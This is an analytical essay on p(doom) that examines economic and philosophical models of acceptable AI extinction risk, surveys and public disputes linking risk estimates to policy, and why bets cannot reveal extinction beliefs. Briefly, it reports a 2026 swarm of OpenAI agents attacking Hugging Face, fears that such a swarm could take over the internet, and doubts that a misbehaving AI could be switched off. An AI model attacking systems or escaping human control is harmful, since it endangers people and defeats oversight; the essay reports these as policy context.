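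Jones also considered a risk that builds up over time. In this version, AI again brings 10% growth, but every year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. With γ at 1, the best plan is to use it for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the planner should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. A 2% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption costs 12% of a year's consumption, more than the 10% that growth brings. Here a small difference in belief changes the decision completely, even for people who are quite willing to gamble. (Jones described both annual risks as "completely made up".)

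People's circumstances matter as well as their values. With γ at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth only 2.5 times their annual consumption. A 2% annual risk is then equivalent to losing 5% of a year's consumption, and 10% growth would be worth that risk. Jones concluded that poorer people would be more willing than richer ones to take such gambles because they have more to gain from higher living standards.

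Jones acknowledged that his models leave out important factors. Spending on safety might lower the risk, in which case it might be best to wait. His planner also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected more strongly that the paper ignored the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalued options that risk it.

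That objection is partly right. Jones counts people who haven't been born yet, but in his main calculations the weight on the future shrinks by 2% a year. If living standards stayed constant, only about 14% of the total value would lie more than a century ahead. Giving the future more weight lowered the highest acceptable risk in some cases and raised it in others. For infinite consumption with γ at 2, it fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI had no effect on mortality, but rose from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halved the death rate, because many more generations would enjoy longer lives. The 91.2% is fragile, since it comes from a case in which lower mortality leaves the future almost undiscounted. Still, caring more about future generations doesn't automatically make a person more cautious about AI.

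Growiec and Prettner (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which compared scenarios in which AI takes over the world's main decisions. They found that a planner with realistic risk aversion who can't reduce the risk of extinction to zero may prefer to do without such AI altogether. The result changed only when utility had no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk. Jones's figures for longer lives suggest that large enough medical benefits could also change the result.

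Growiec and Prettner mainly recommend spending more on safety, and a much lower probability of catastrophe is enough to justify that. Even Ben, who puts the probability at 0.1%, should be willing to give up about 0.3% of AI's benefits to remove the risk. Each policy has its own probability threshold, so people who disagree about a pause may agree about measures that give up less of AI's benefits.

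### People alive now and people not yet born

Bostrom's paper gives future generations no weight at all. He adopted what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and left for later the impersonal perspective, which also considers everyone who might ever live. People now alive can expect, on average, about another 40 years. If superintelligence brought their death rate down to that of healthy 20-year-olds and kept it there, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then give them more years, on average, than never launching it, provided that

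(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97.1%. In the threshold formula, the loss from a catastrophe is 40 years and the gain from success is 1,360 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33.3%.

Bostrom compared launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, so Bostrom calculated how long to wait. In his basic model, about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year before the launch, and safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a fixed proportion each year. Even if people share the same values and Ann's p(doom) of 20% for a launch today, the best delay depends on how fast research reduces that risk. If research reduces it by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because too many people would die waiting for too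 little extra safety. If research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, and if research halves it every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If research reduces it by 90% a year, the best delay falls to 1.3 years, because the work is soon done.

A person could also oppose a pause today and support one later without changing their p(doom) or their values. Bostrom, for example, expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing AI quickly until it is capable of superintelligence, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

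Even people who thought only of themselves would disagree about timing. Bostrom points out that somebody who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, while somebody young and comfortable has more reason to wait.

Critics objected mainly to what the calculation leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complained that it omits future generations and consent, and that it counts people's well-being instead of their preferences. He guessed that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection applies whatever the values of b and L. Someone could accept Bostrom's arithmetic but believe that developers have no right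 to gamble on other people's behalf, and so oppose building superintelligence even when the probability of catastrophe is well below their own threshold.

Bostrom answered some similar criticisms in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit argued that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for parents favours haste. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom said that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. That is a fair reply, but it means that 97% can't be read as the risk Bostrom himself would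 accept.

Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about how much governments care about future people. Habryka pointed to climate policy and to plans to store nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on these than on people alive today, and that they leave large debts to later generations. This is what Stevenson called a disagreement about attitudes, so evidence could in principle settle it.

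Bostrom's threshold can fall to Ann's without extreme concern for the future. If extinction would also prevent F years of life among people not yet born for every person alive today, and superintelligence would have no other effect on those years, his figures give a threshold of 1,360 / (1,400 + F). This falls to 5% when F is about 26,000, the number of years of life there would be per person alive today if humanity stayed at its present size for another 26,000 years. Someone who gave full weight to a future lasting millions of years would have a threshold well below 1%.

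Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays to new technology can be worthwhile if they make human extinction less likely. But humanity faces other dangers while it waits, and superintelligence might reduce them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of deploying AGI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

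### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

All these calculations use expected utility, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that rational people may do something else. Under the theory that Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies to climate policy, a person also has an attitude to risk, which determines how much weight they give to better and worse outcomes. For a gamble between success and catastrophe, the value of proceeding is

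−L + r(1 − p) × (b + L)

Here r is a function that turns the probability of the better outcome into the weight the person gives it. If r leaves the probability unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r makes the weight smaller than the probability, the person is cautious and gives a catastrophe more weight than its probability.

In Buchak's climate example, unrestricted industry gives future people a 5% chance of disaster, with a utility of −10,000, and a 95% chance of prosperity, with a utility of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but reduces the utility of the good outcome to zero. Unrestricted industry has an expected utility of −25 and limiting emissions has −100, so someone who maximizes expected utility chooses industry. Buchak then considers a more cautious person who accepts the same probabilities and utilities but weights the better outcome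 by its probability raised to the power of 2.5. The 5% chance of disaster then gets about 12% of the weight. Industry scores about −764 and limiting emissions about −248, so this person chooses the limits.

Ben's threshold of 30% means that he thinks a catastrophe would be about 2.3 times as bad as success would be good. If he kept those values but became as cautious as the person in Buchak's example, his threshold would fall to about 13%. He would then want to stop at a probability of 20%, even though he thought a catastrophe no more likely and no worse than before.

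Buchak argues that evidence may bring people closer to agreement on probabilities, and argument may do the same for how good various outcomes are, but that there is "little hope of converging" on a single attitude to risk. She does consider some attitudes unreasonable, such as looking only at the worst possible outcome, which gives no weight to what might go well. Among reasonable attitudes, differences matter most when the stakes are very unequal and the gamble happens only once. A person who bets on a hundred coin tosses can expect good and bad luck roughly to cancel out, but if humanity goes extinct, no later gamble can make up for the loss.

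Defenders of expected utility reply that somebody who turns down a gamble with a favourable expected utility may value the good outcome less than was assumed. On this view, Ben's caution would show that he had misjudged b or L, and explaining it would not require a separate attitude to risk. The two theories describe his psychology differently, but under either one he could refuse the gamble while agreeing with Ann about p.

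Buchak thinks that people choosing on behalf of others should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would, unless they know how much risk those others would accept. For example, a driver who discovers that the seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Since nobody knows what risks future people would accept, Buchak concludes that climate policy should be very cautious. If the same rule applied to AI, it would favour low thresholds for taking precautions, even among people who enjoy taking risks themselves.

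This argument fits extinction less well than it fits climate change, because the future people whose wishes are supposed to count would never exist if the gamble went badly. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) raises a related difficulty, the non-identity problem, which arises because today's choices affect which people will exist.

Caution can also count against preventing extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew argued that decision theories which give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes recommend bringing extinction forward. A long future might contain an enormous amount of suffering, and for a sufficiently cautious person that possibility can outweigh a larger chance of a good future. Many readers will take this conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises, and Pettigrew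 leaves open whether they should. But a very cautious person who feared that AI would bring about a future worse than extinction might accept a higher p(doom), if p(doom) meant the probability of human extinction.

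## How closely stated probabilities track policy positions

In theory, people with the same p(doom) can want opposite policies, and people with very different p(doom)s can want the same one. The best way to find out how often either happens would be to survey many people, asking how likely a precisely defined catastrophe is with and without a pause, and then whether they would support the pause. The existing evidence consists of a few public disputes in which people have explained their positions at length, and some surveys, none of which measured both a numerical probability and support for a particular policy.

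### Opposed forecasters with a shared list of policies

In April 2025 two forecasts came out that readers soon treated as the poles of the debate about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, told a story in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did. That November these five and the researcher Nicholas Carlini set out what they agreed about in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on a good deal of policy:

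- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate their systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should build up the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, and should look out for any company that is secretly using AI to improve its own AI at great speed.
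- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Alignment research deserves investment, and in the meantime people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

The joint essay is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that forecasts hardly matter to policy, because neither side gave a p(doom). They differed over when "strong AGI" would arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon, and they doubted that anyone could build it in a laboratory without long experience of the real world. In their 2024 article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter they later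 renamed AI as Normal Technology, they argued that such probabilities have neither past cases nor a reliable theory behind them. Their credence in catastrophe is presumably far below Kokotajlo's, but the joint essay doesn't show how large the gap is.

The two sides also had similar forecasts for the next few years, when the policies would take effect. At a workshop in July 2025, some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. They all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that even in early 2029 AI would not be discovering new science independently. (The second forecast now looks wrong. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.) So the two sides may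 agree on policy because their near-term forecasts are similar.

Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed with the *AI 2027* group that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Much of the dispute between them is therefore over how likely that scenario is. They also disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to work even where alignment fails, while the *AI 2027* group expects those controls to break down as AI becomes superhuman.

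### Where the agreement stops

The shared list doesn't include a pause. The obvious explanation is that most of the listed measures give up little of what AI has to offer, so even a small probability of catastrophe justifies them. But some of them demand more of the companies concerned. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported. Keeping AI from running technology companies could also become expensive. By June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

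Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better explanation, that some measures help whichever forecast is right. Transparency is useful whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an uncontrollable superintelligence. Licences that restrict who may build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they would mostly concentrate power in a few companies. Freely available models spread power more widely but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

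Suppose that licensing would do 10 units of good if superintelligence is coming and 1 unit of harm if it isn't. Someone who puts the probability of superintelligence above 1/11, or about 9%, should favour licensing, and someone who puts it lower should oppose it. If a measure such as auditing would do good in both cases, nobody has a reason to oppose it, whatever probability they assign. Forecasters who disagree about the probability can therefore be expected to agree about audits but disagree about licensing, even if they all have the same values.

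In their 2024 article, Narayanan and Kapoor came close to saying that they would support stronger measures if their forecast changed. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the site's definition of parity, which was based on exam results, was too weak to mean much. But they wrote that if they had agreed with the forecast in its ordinary sense, they would have supported making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. People rarely say in advance how a change of belief would change the policies they support, and their statement is evidence that part of the dispute comes from differing beliefs.

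They might still oppose a pause. They believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and anyone who believes that has more reason to oppose restrictions as p(doom) rises. A reader of the article reasonably asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if forecasts about extinction are so unreliable. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone with that principle could have a high p(doom) and still think a government had no right to act on it while so many people disagreed.

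The principle does not rule out every restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) hold measures to a higher standard if they act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies for what other people do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. A reply from the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their theses. Four are about AI itself, such as how fast it will spread. The other two are about whether governments should give low priority to risks that are speculative or not yet immediate, and people who agreed about the technology could still disagree about those.

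Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025 that agreeing on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs, and that even the "easy" measures would be a huge challenge in practice. They have been right about the difficulty so far, because in their 2026 essay they could cite no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers, although both camps wanted all three.

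### High estimates and continued development

The same p(doom) can alarm one person and reassure another. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said they would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. Despite this optimism, Khan recently argued that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm (cited in Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

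Dario Amodei has put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and Ronacher found a range of 10–25% attributed to him on Wikipedia. Amodei nonetheless runs Anthropic, one of the two or three companies furthest ahead in building the technology. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet" in a statement quoted by Lawfare. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others.

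On this argument, the company should compare the risk if it continues with the risk if it alone stops. Suppose two companies are racing, and the probability of catastrophe is 20% if both continue, 19% if one drops out and 5% if both slow down. A company that dropped out alone would give up its profits and its influence over the technology to lower the risk by one percentage point, while a binding agreement to slow down would lower it by fifteen. The head of that company could keep building and campaign for an agreement without contradicting themselves. A competitor who thought AI perfectly safe would also keep building, so the two companies would behave alike in the market even though their leaders held very different views of the risk.

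More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took roughly this position in July 2026, when they signed "Pacing the Frontier". Axios described their situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but whoever slows down alone loses. The signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Someone who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could sign this statement, and so could Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

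People can also make the race argument without any particular p(doom). "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". His first claim is a forecast of what China would do, and his second is about how bad losing would be. Someone who thought losing would be less terrible could accept the forecast and still want to slow down. Another weakness of the race argument is that a company's own work may speed up the race. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

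### Amodei's change of policy and his critics

Amodei's views on policy changed considerably during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 had called for "extreme actions" without evidence to justify them. He favoured transparency laws first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that this was too slow for his own timeline. He expected powerful AI within one or two years, but California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law.

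By September he wanted to slow the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-level access, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. He stressed that this did not mean halting progress. In November he outlined legislation that would limit how fast AI could improve itself, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

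Some of Amodei's reasons for changing his mind about slowing down are also reasons to think catastrophe more likely. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. But another of his reasons doesn't depend on p(doom). He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Someone whose p(doom) had not changed since 2023 could have changed their mind about slowing down for that reason alone.

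He opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic changed its mind about safety, so by his own account his opposition rests at least partly on that belief. He also rejected the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", since the risk depends on how people build it. Readers therefore can't infer from his 25% estimate how dangerous he thinks AI would be under the policies he recommends.

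Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." The decision to go public depends on many other things, however, so it is weak evidence of Amodei's p(doom). Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry police itself. He argues that banks accept on-site supervisors because the government requires it, and that an evaluator working among Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for a job there. He expects the arrangement to end up like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Someone could agree with all of this whether their p(doom) was 1% or 50%. The two men's positions were closer than Karpf allowed, though, because Amodei had also called on governments to require evaluators at other companies.

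Armin Ronacher opposed the September essay, although he said he shared Amodei's observations. But the two also disagree about the danger. Later in the same post, Ronacher wrote that he did not expect AI to cause extinction, and that humanity wouldn't have much to worry about even if nobody slowed down.

Ronacher and Amodei also disagree about who should control AI. Ronacher dislikes the idea of a few American corporations deciding who may use models trained on everyone's data. He would rather force them to release the models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy, and he thinks wide access would by itself slow the race. If he came to share Amodei's estimate, he might reconsider this remedy, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. He would presumably still object to the public having to buy back the benefits of its own data.

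### What the surveys measured

Individual cases can show only that a combination of views is possible. Three surveys give some idea of how common such combinations are. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) polled American voters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people with training or experience in machine learning.

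| Survey | Respondents | Question about belief | Question closest to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | which two issues matter most |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, March 2026 | probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
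| Field | 111 AI experts | agreement with nine statements about AI, on a scale from 1 to 5 | when to build AGI: never, eventually, soon or as fast as possible |

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of other voters, and rounding in the poll's figures could account for the whole difference.

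Each voter could name only two issues, and someone might support a ban on superintelligence while worrying more about the rent, so the result doesn't mean that voters "don't care", as the headline put it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. His explanation fits another result, that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI.

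At Harvard, the median answer about the probability of catastrophe rose during the event from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, though it had little room to rise, and strong agreement went from 73% to 85%. The answers from before the talk are more informative, because 43% of the audience put the probability below 40% but only 7% failed to agree that the risk should be a priority. At least 36% of the audience therefore put the probability below 40% and still agreed. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, far more than the 27% who told The Argument that extinction was likely. The statement contains no specific measure and agreeing with it requires no sacrifice, so like the joint essay's list, it can attract people with very different probabilities.

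The audience was also far from typical, since people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker, Nate Soares, wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky and carried out the survey with Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares did not report whether the people who raised their probabilities also came to see the risk as a higher priority.

Field's survey gives the clearest sign that beliefs and policy preferences go together. Among the nine statements experts rated was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which averaged 3.4 out of 5 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. The timing experts wanted for AGI also correlated strongly with how seriously they took the risk. But despite the paper's title, Field did not ask anyone for a p(doom). Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people who received the survey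 answered it.

The experts did not divide neatly into two camps, either. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. AI safety researchers had the least confidence in turning AI off, with an average of 1.3, but most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" rather than never.

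### Which way the influence runs

Experts who doubt that a dangerous AI could be switched off may want to delay AGI for that reason. Alternatively, people who want AGI soon, because of their work or their hopes for it, may be more inclined to believe that a dangerous AI could be switched off. Field's correlation is consistent with both explanations.

Occupation could also produce a correlation without either view influencing the other. Suppose that 90% of safety researchers doubt that an off switch would work and 90% want AGI delayed, that both figures are 30% among academics, and that the two views are unrelated within each group. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, 45% of people would hold both views, compared with 36% if the views were unrelated across the whole sample. The combined figures would show a correlation between belief and policy position that came entirely from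 the difference between the two occupations.

In Field's survey, 15% of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read that research.

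An experiment can separate these explanations if it changes people's beliefs and then checks whether their policy preferences follow. Field randomly assigned the experts to read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. The texts barely changed anyone's beliefs, so the experiment could show little about whether policy preferences follow them. The talk at Harvard did change beliefs, but it had no comparison group and may have changed people's priorities directly rather than through their probability estimates.

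A weak correlation is also hard to interpret, because people differ in how high a risk they would accept before wanting to stop. Ann, whose threshold is 5%, would want a pause if her p(doom) were 10%, while Ben, whose threshold is 30%, would want to proceed if his were 20%. In a survey, the person with the lower estimate would be the one asking for a pause, even though each would switch sides if their own estimate moved far enough.

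Better evidence would come from following the same people through an event that changed their p(doom) but gave them no other reason to change their policy positions. The attack on Hugging Face wasn't such an event, at least for Amodei. It made him more worried about AI, but it also gave researchers a detailed example of misaligned behaviour to study, and he thinks having such examples is part of what makes slowing down worthwhile.

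## Why bets and behaviour do not reveal a person's p(doom)

What people do depends on what they want as well as on what they believe, and with extinction the two are unusually hard to separate. Many economists still trust what people do with their money more than what they say in surveys. Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", a phrase that Noah Smith disputes in an essay excerpted in the LessWrong post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) applies Tabarrok's idea to p(doom). Caplan, also an economist, had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. If he is right, many high p(doom)s are insincere, and behaviour is a better guide to what people believe.

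### From choices to credences

Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay, which tied belief to action, also described how to measure a credence. The method starts with an "ethically neutral" event, Ramsey's term for one that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin toss. If the person doesn't mind whether heads or tails wins them the better of two prizes, their credence in heads is one half. Bets on the coin can then be used to measure how much they want other things. Someone who is indifferent between a week's holiday for certain and a coin toss between a month's holiday and none values the week exactly halfway between the month and no holiday.

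Once the prizes have numbers, a person's other credences can be worked out from their preferences. Suppose the worst prize scores 0, the best scores 1 and a middling one scores 0.1. If a person is indifferent between the middling prize for certain and a gamble that gives the best prize if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and the worst if it doesn't, their credence in the catastrophe is 0.1.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, the standard version of this approach, starts from simpler choices. A person chooses between receiving $100 if the catastrophe happens and receiving $100 if a wheel with 100 equal slots stops on a red one. If they choose the catastrophe option when nine slots are red and the wheel option when eleven are, their credence in the catastrophe is about 10%.

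Both methods work only if a prize is worth the same however the world turns out. If $100 is worth less after a catastrophe than in an ordinary year, the person will choose the wheel too often, and their credence will look lower than it is.

### When the value of money depends on the outcome

Economists call this state-dependent utility. A bet reveals only the product of how probable a person thinks each state is and how much they would value a dollar in it. The table shows three people considering a ticket that pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe with many survivors. They pay for the ticket whether or not the catastrophe happens.

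| Credence in catastrophe | Value of a dollar after a catastrophe | Value of a dollar otherwise | Products | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 1 | 0.2375 and 0.95 | 20 cents |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 20 cents |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 and 0.5 | 20 cents |

The person at 5% may expect to need every dollar for food after a catastrophe, while the person at 50% may expect there to be little left to buy. In all three rows the second product is four times the first, so all three people will make the same choice about every small bet on the catastrophe, and Savage's method will assign each of them a credence of 20%.

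According to Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, the economist Edi Karni has often pointed out how general this problem is. We can start with any set of probabilities, multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. If we also divide the value of prizes in each state by that state's number, the person's choices stay the same.

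Even if we assume that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens, the probability we infer from their bets depends on which currency we assume this about, and the bets don't show which to choose. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in their 1990 paper on state-dependent utilities, using dollars and yen. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if one party wins an election and 200 yen if the other does, and that somebody is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the first party wins and a dollar if the second wins. If dollars have a constant value, this person thinks the parties are equally likely to win. But the same person is also indifferent between 100 yen if the first party wins and 200 yen if the second does, so if yen have a constant value, they think the first party is twice as likely to win.

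When the economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter, Savage replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" (Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*). They discussed a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. In Baccelli's version, the man is himself a surgeon, so his opinion of her chances would be worth having. He thinks she has a 50% chance of survival, but if she died he would be so devastated that money would mean nothing to him. He therefore won't bet a cent on her death at any odds. His choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions, yet anyone using Savage's method would conclude that he is certain she will live.

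Bets on extinction don't reveal how likely people think it is, because nobody would be there to collect. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone has no more reason to buy a ticket that pays out afterwards than someone who is sure it won't. Baccelli shows that, in general, the only safe conclusion about beliefs is that people give an event a probability above zero if their choices show that they care what they would receive in it. We can't draw even that conclusion about extinction, since nobody would be left to receive anything.

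Paying people for accurate forecasts has the same problem. Tsakas shows that the usual payment schemes elicit honest answers only from people who have no stake in the outcome. Suppose a survey promises to pay its forecasters in 2050, and to pay them less the further their probability was from what happened. They can be paid only if humanity survives, and in that case those who answered 0% get the most. A forecaster with a p(doom) of 50% who cared only about the money would therefore answer 0% too.

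### Paying the pessimist first

The LessWrong post *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution, suggested by the economist Garett Jones (not the Jones who modelled the risks of AI-driven growth), to the problem of collecting winnings after the world ends. The person who expects the world to end receives money now and repays a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date.

In January 2017 Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, the world hasn't ended if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth".

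A simple calculation gives a break-even probability of 50%. Yudkowsky gains $100 for certain and loses $200 if the world survives, so he comes out ahead on average if he thinks the chance of survival is below one half. But this treats a dollar in 2030 as equal to a dollar in 2017. Let r be the annual rate at which a person discounts later money, after inflation and setting aside the chance of extinction. The pessimist in this bet then breaks even when

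p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Discount rate, r | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Someone who needs cash badly enough to discount the future at 10% a year should take Caplan's money even if they are certain the world will survive. So should someone who expects AI to make all survivors rich, because they could then easily spare $200.

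In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either. Financially, there is little difference. Whatever his p(doom), Yudkowsky would have done better to borrow $100 from a bank at a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 2%, if he could. He would have owed $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and in both cases only if the world survived.

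The bet reveals just as little about Caplan. If he had invested the $100 at 2% until 2030, his savings would also have been worthless to him after extinction. He therefore had to compare $129 with $200, again only in the worlds that survive, so his p(doom) didn't affect the comparison. He acknowledged this, calling the bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The chance that Yudkowsky would pay did matter. At 2%, the bet was better than saving as long as Caplan thought the chance of repayment, if the world survived, was above 65%. One commenter suggested that this chance might depend on Yudkowsky's views about AI.

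Yudkowsky also had a reason for betting that had nothing to do with the odds. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on a Go match and one on the presidential election, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky therefore proposed, half jokingly, to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". Sumner thought a bet like this could still be worthwhile as a way to get two prominent people's predictions on record. That is a good reason to bet, but the terms then reveal little that the two couldn't have announced without betting.

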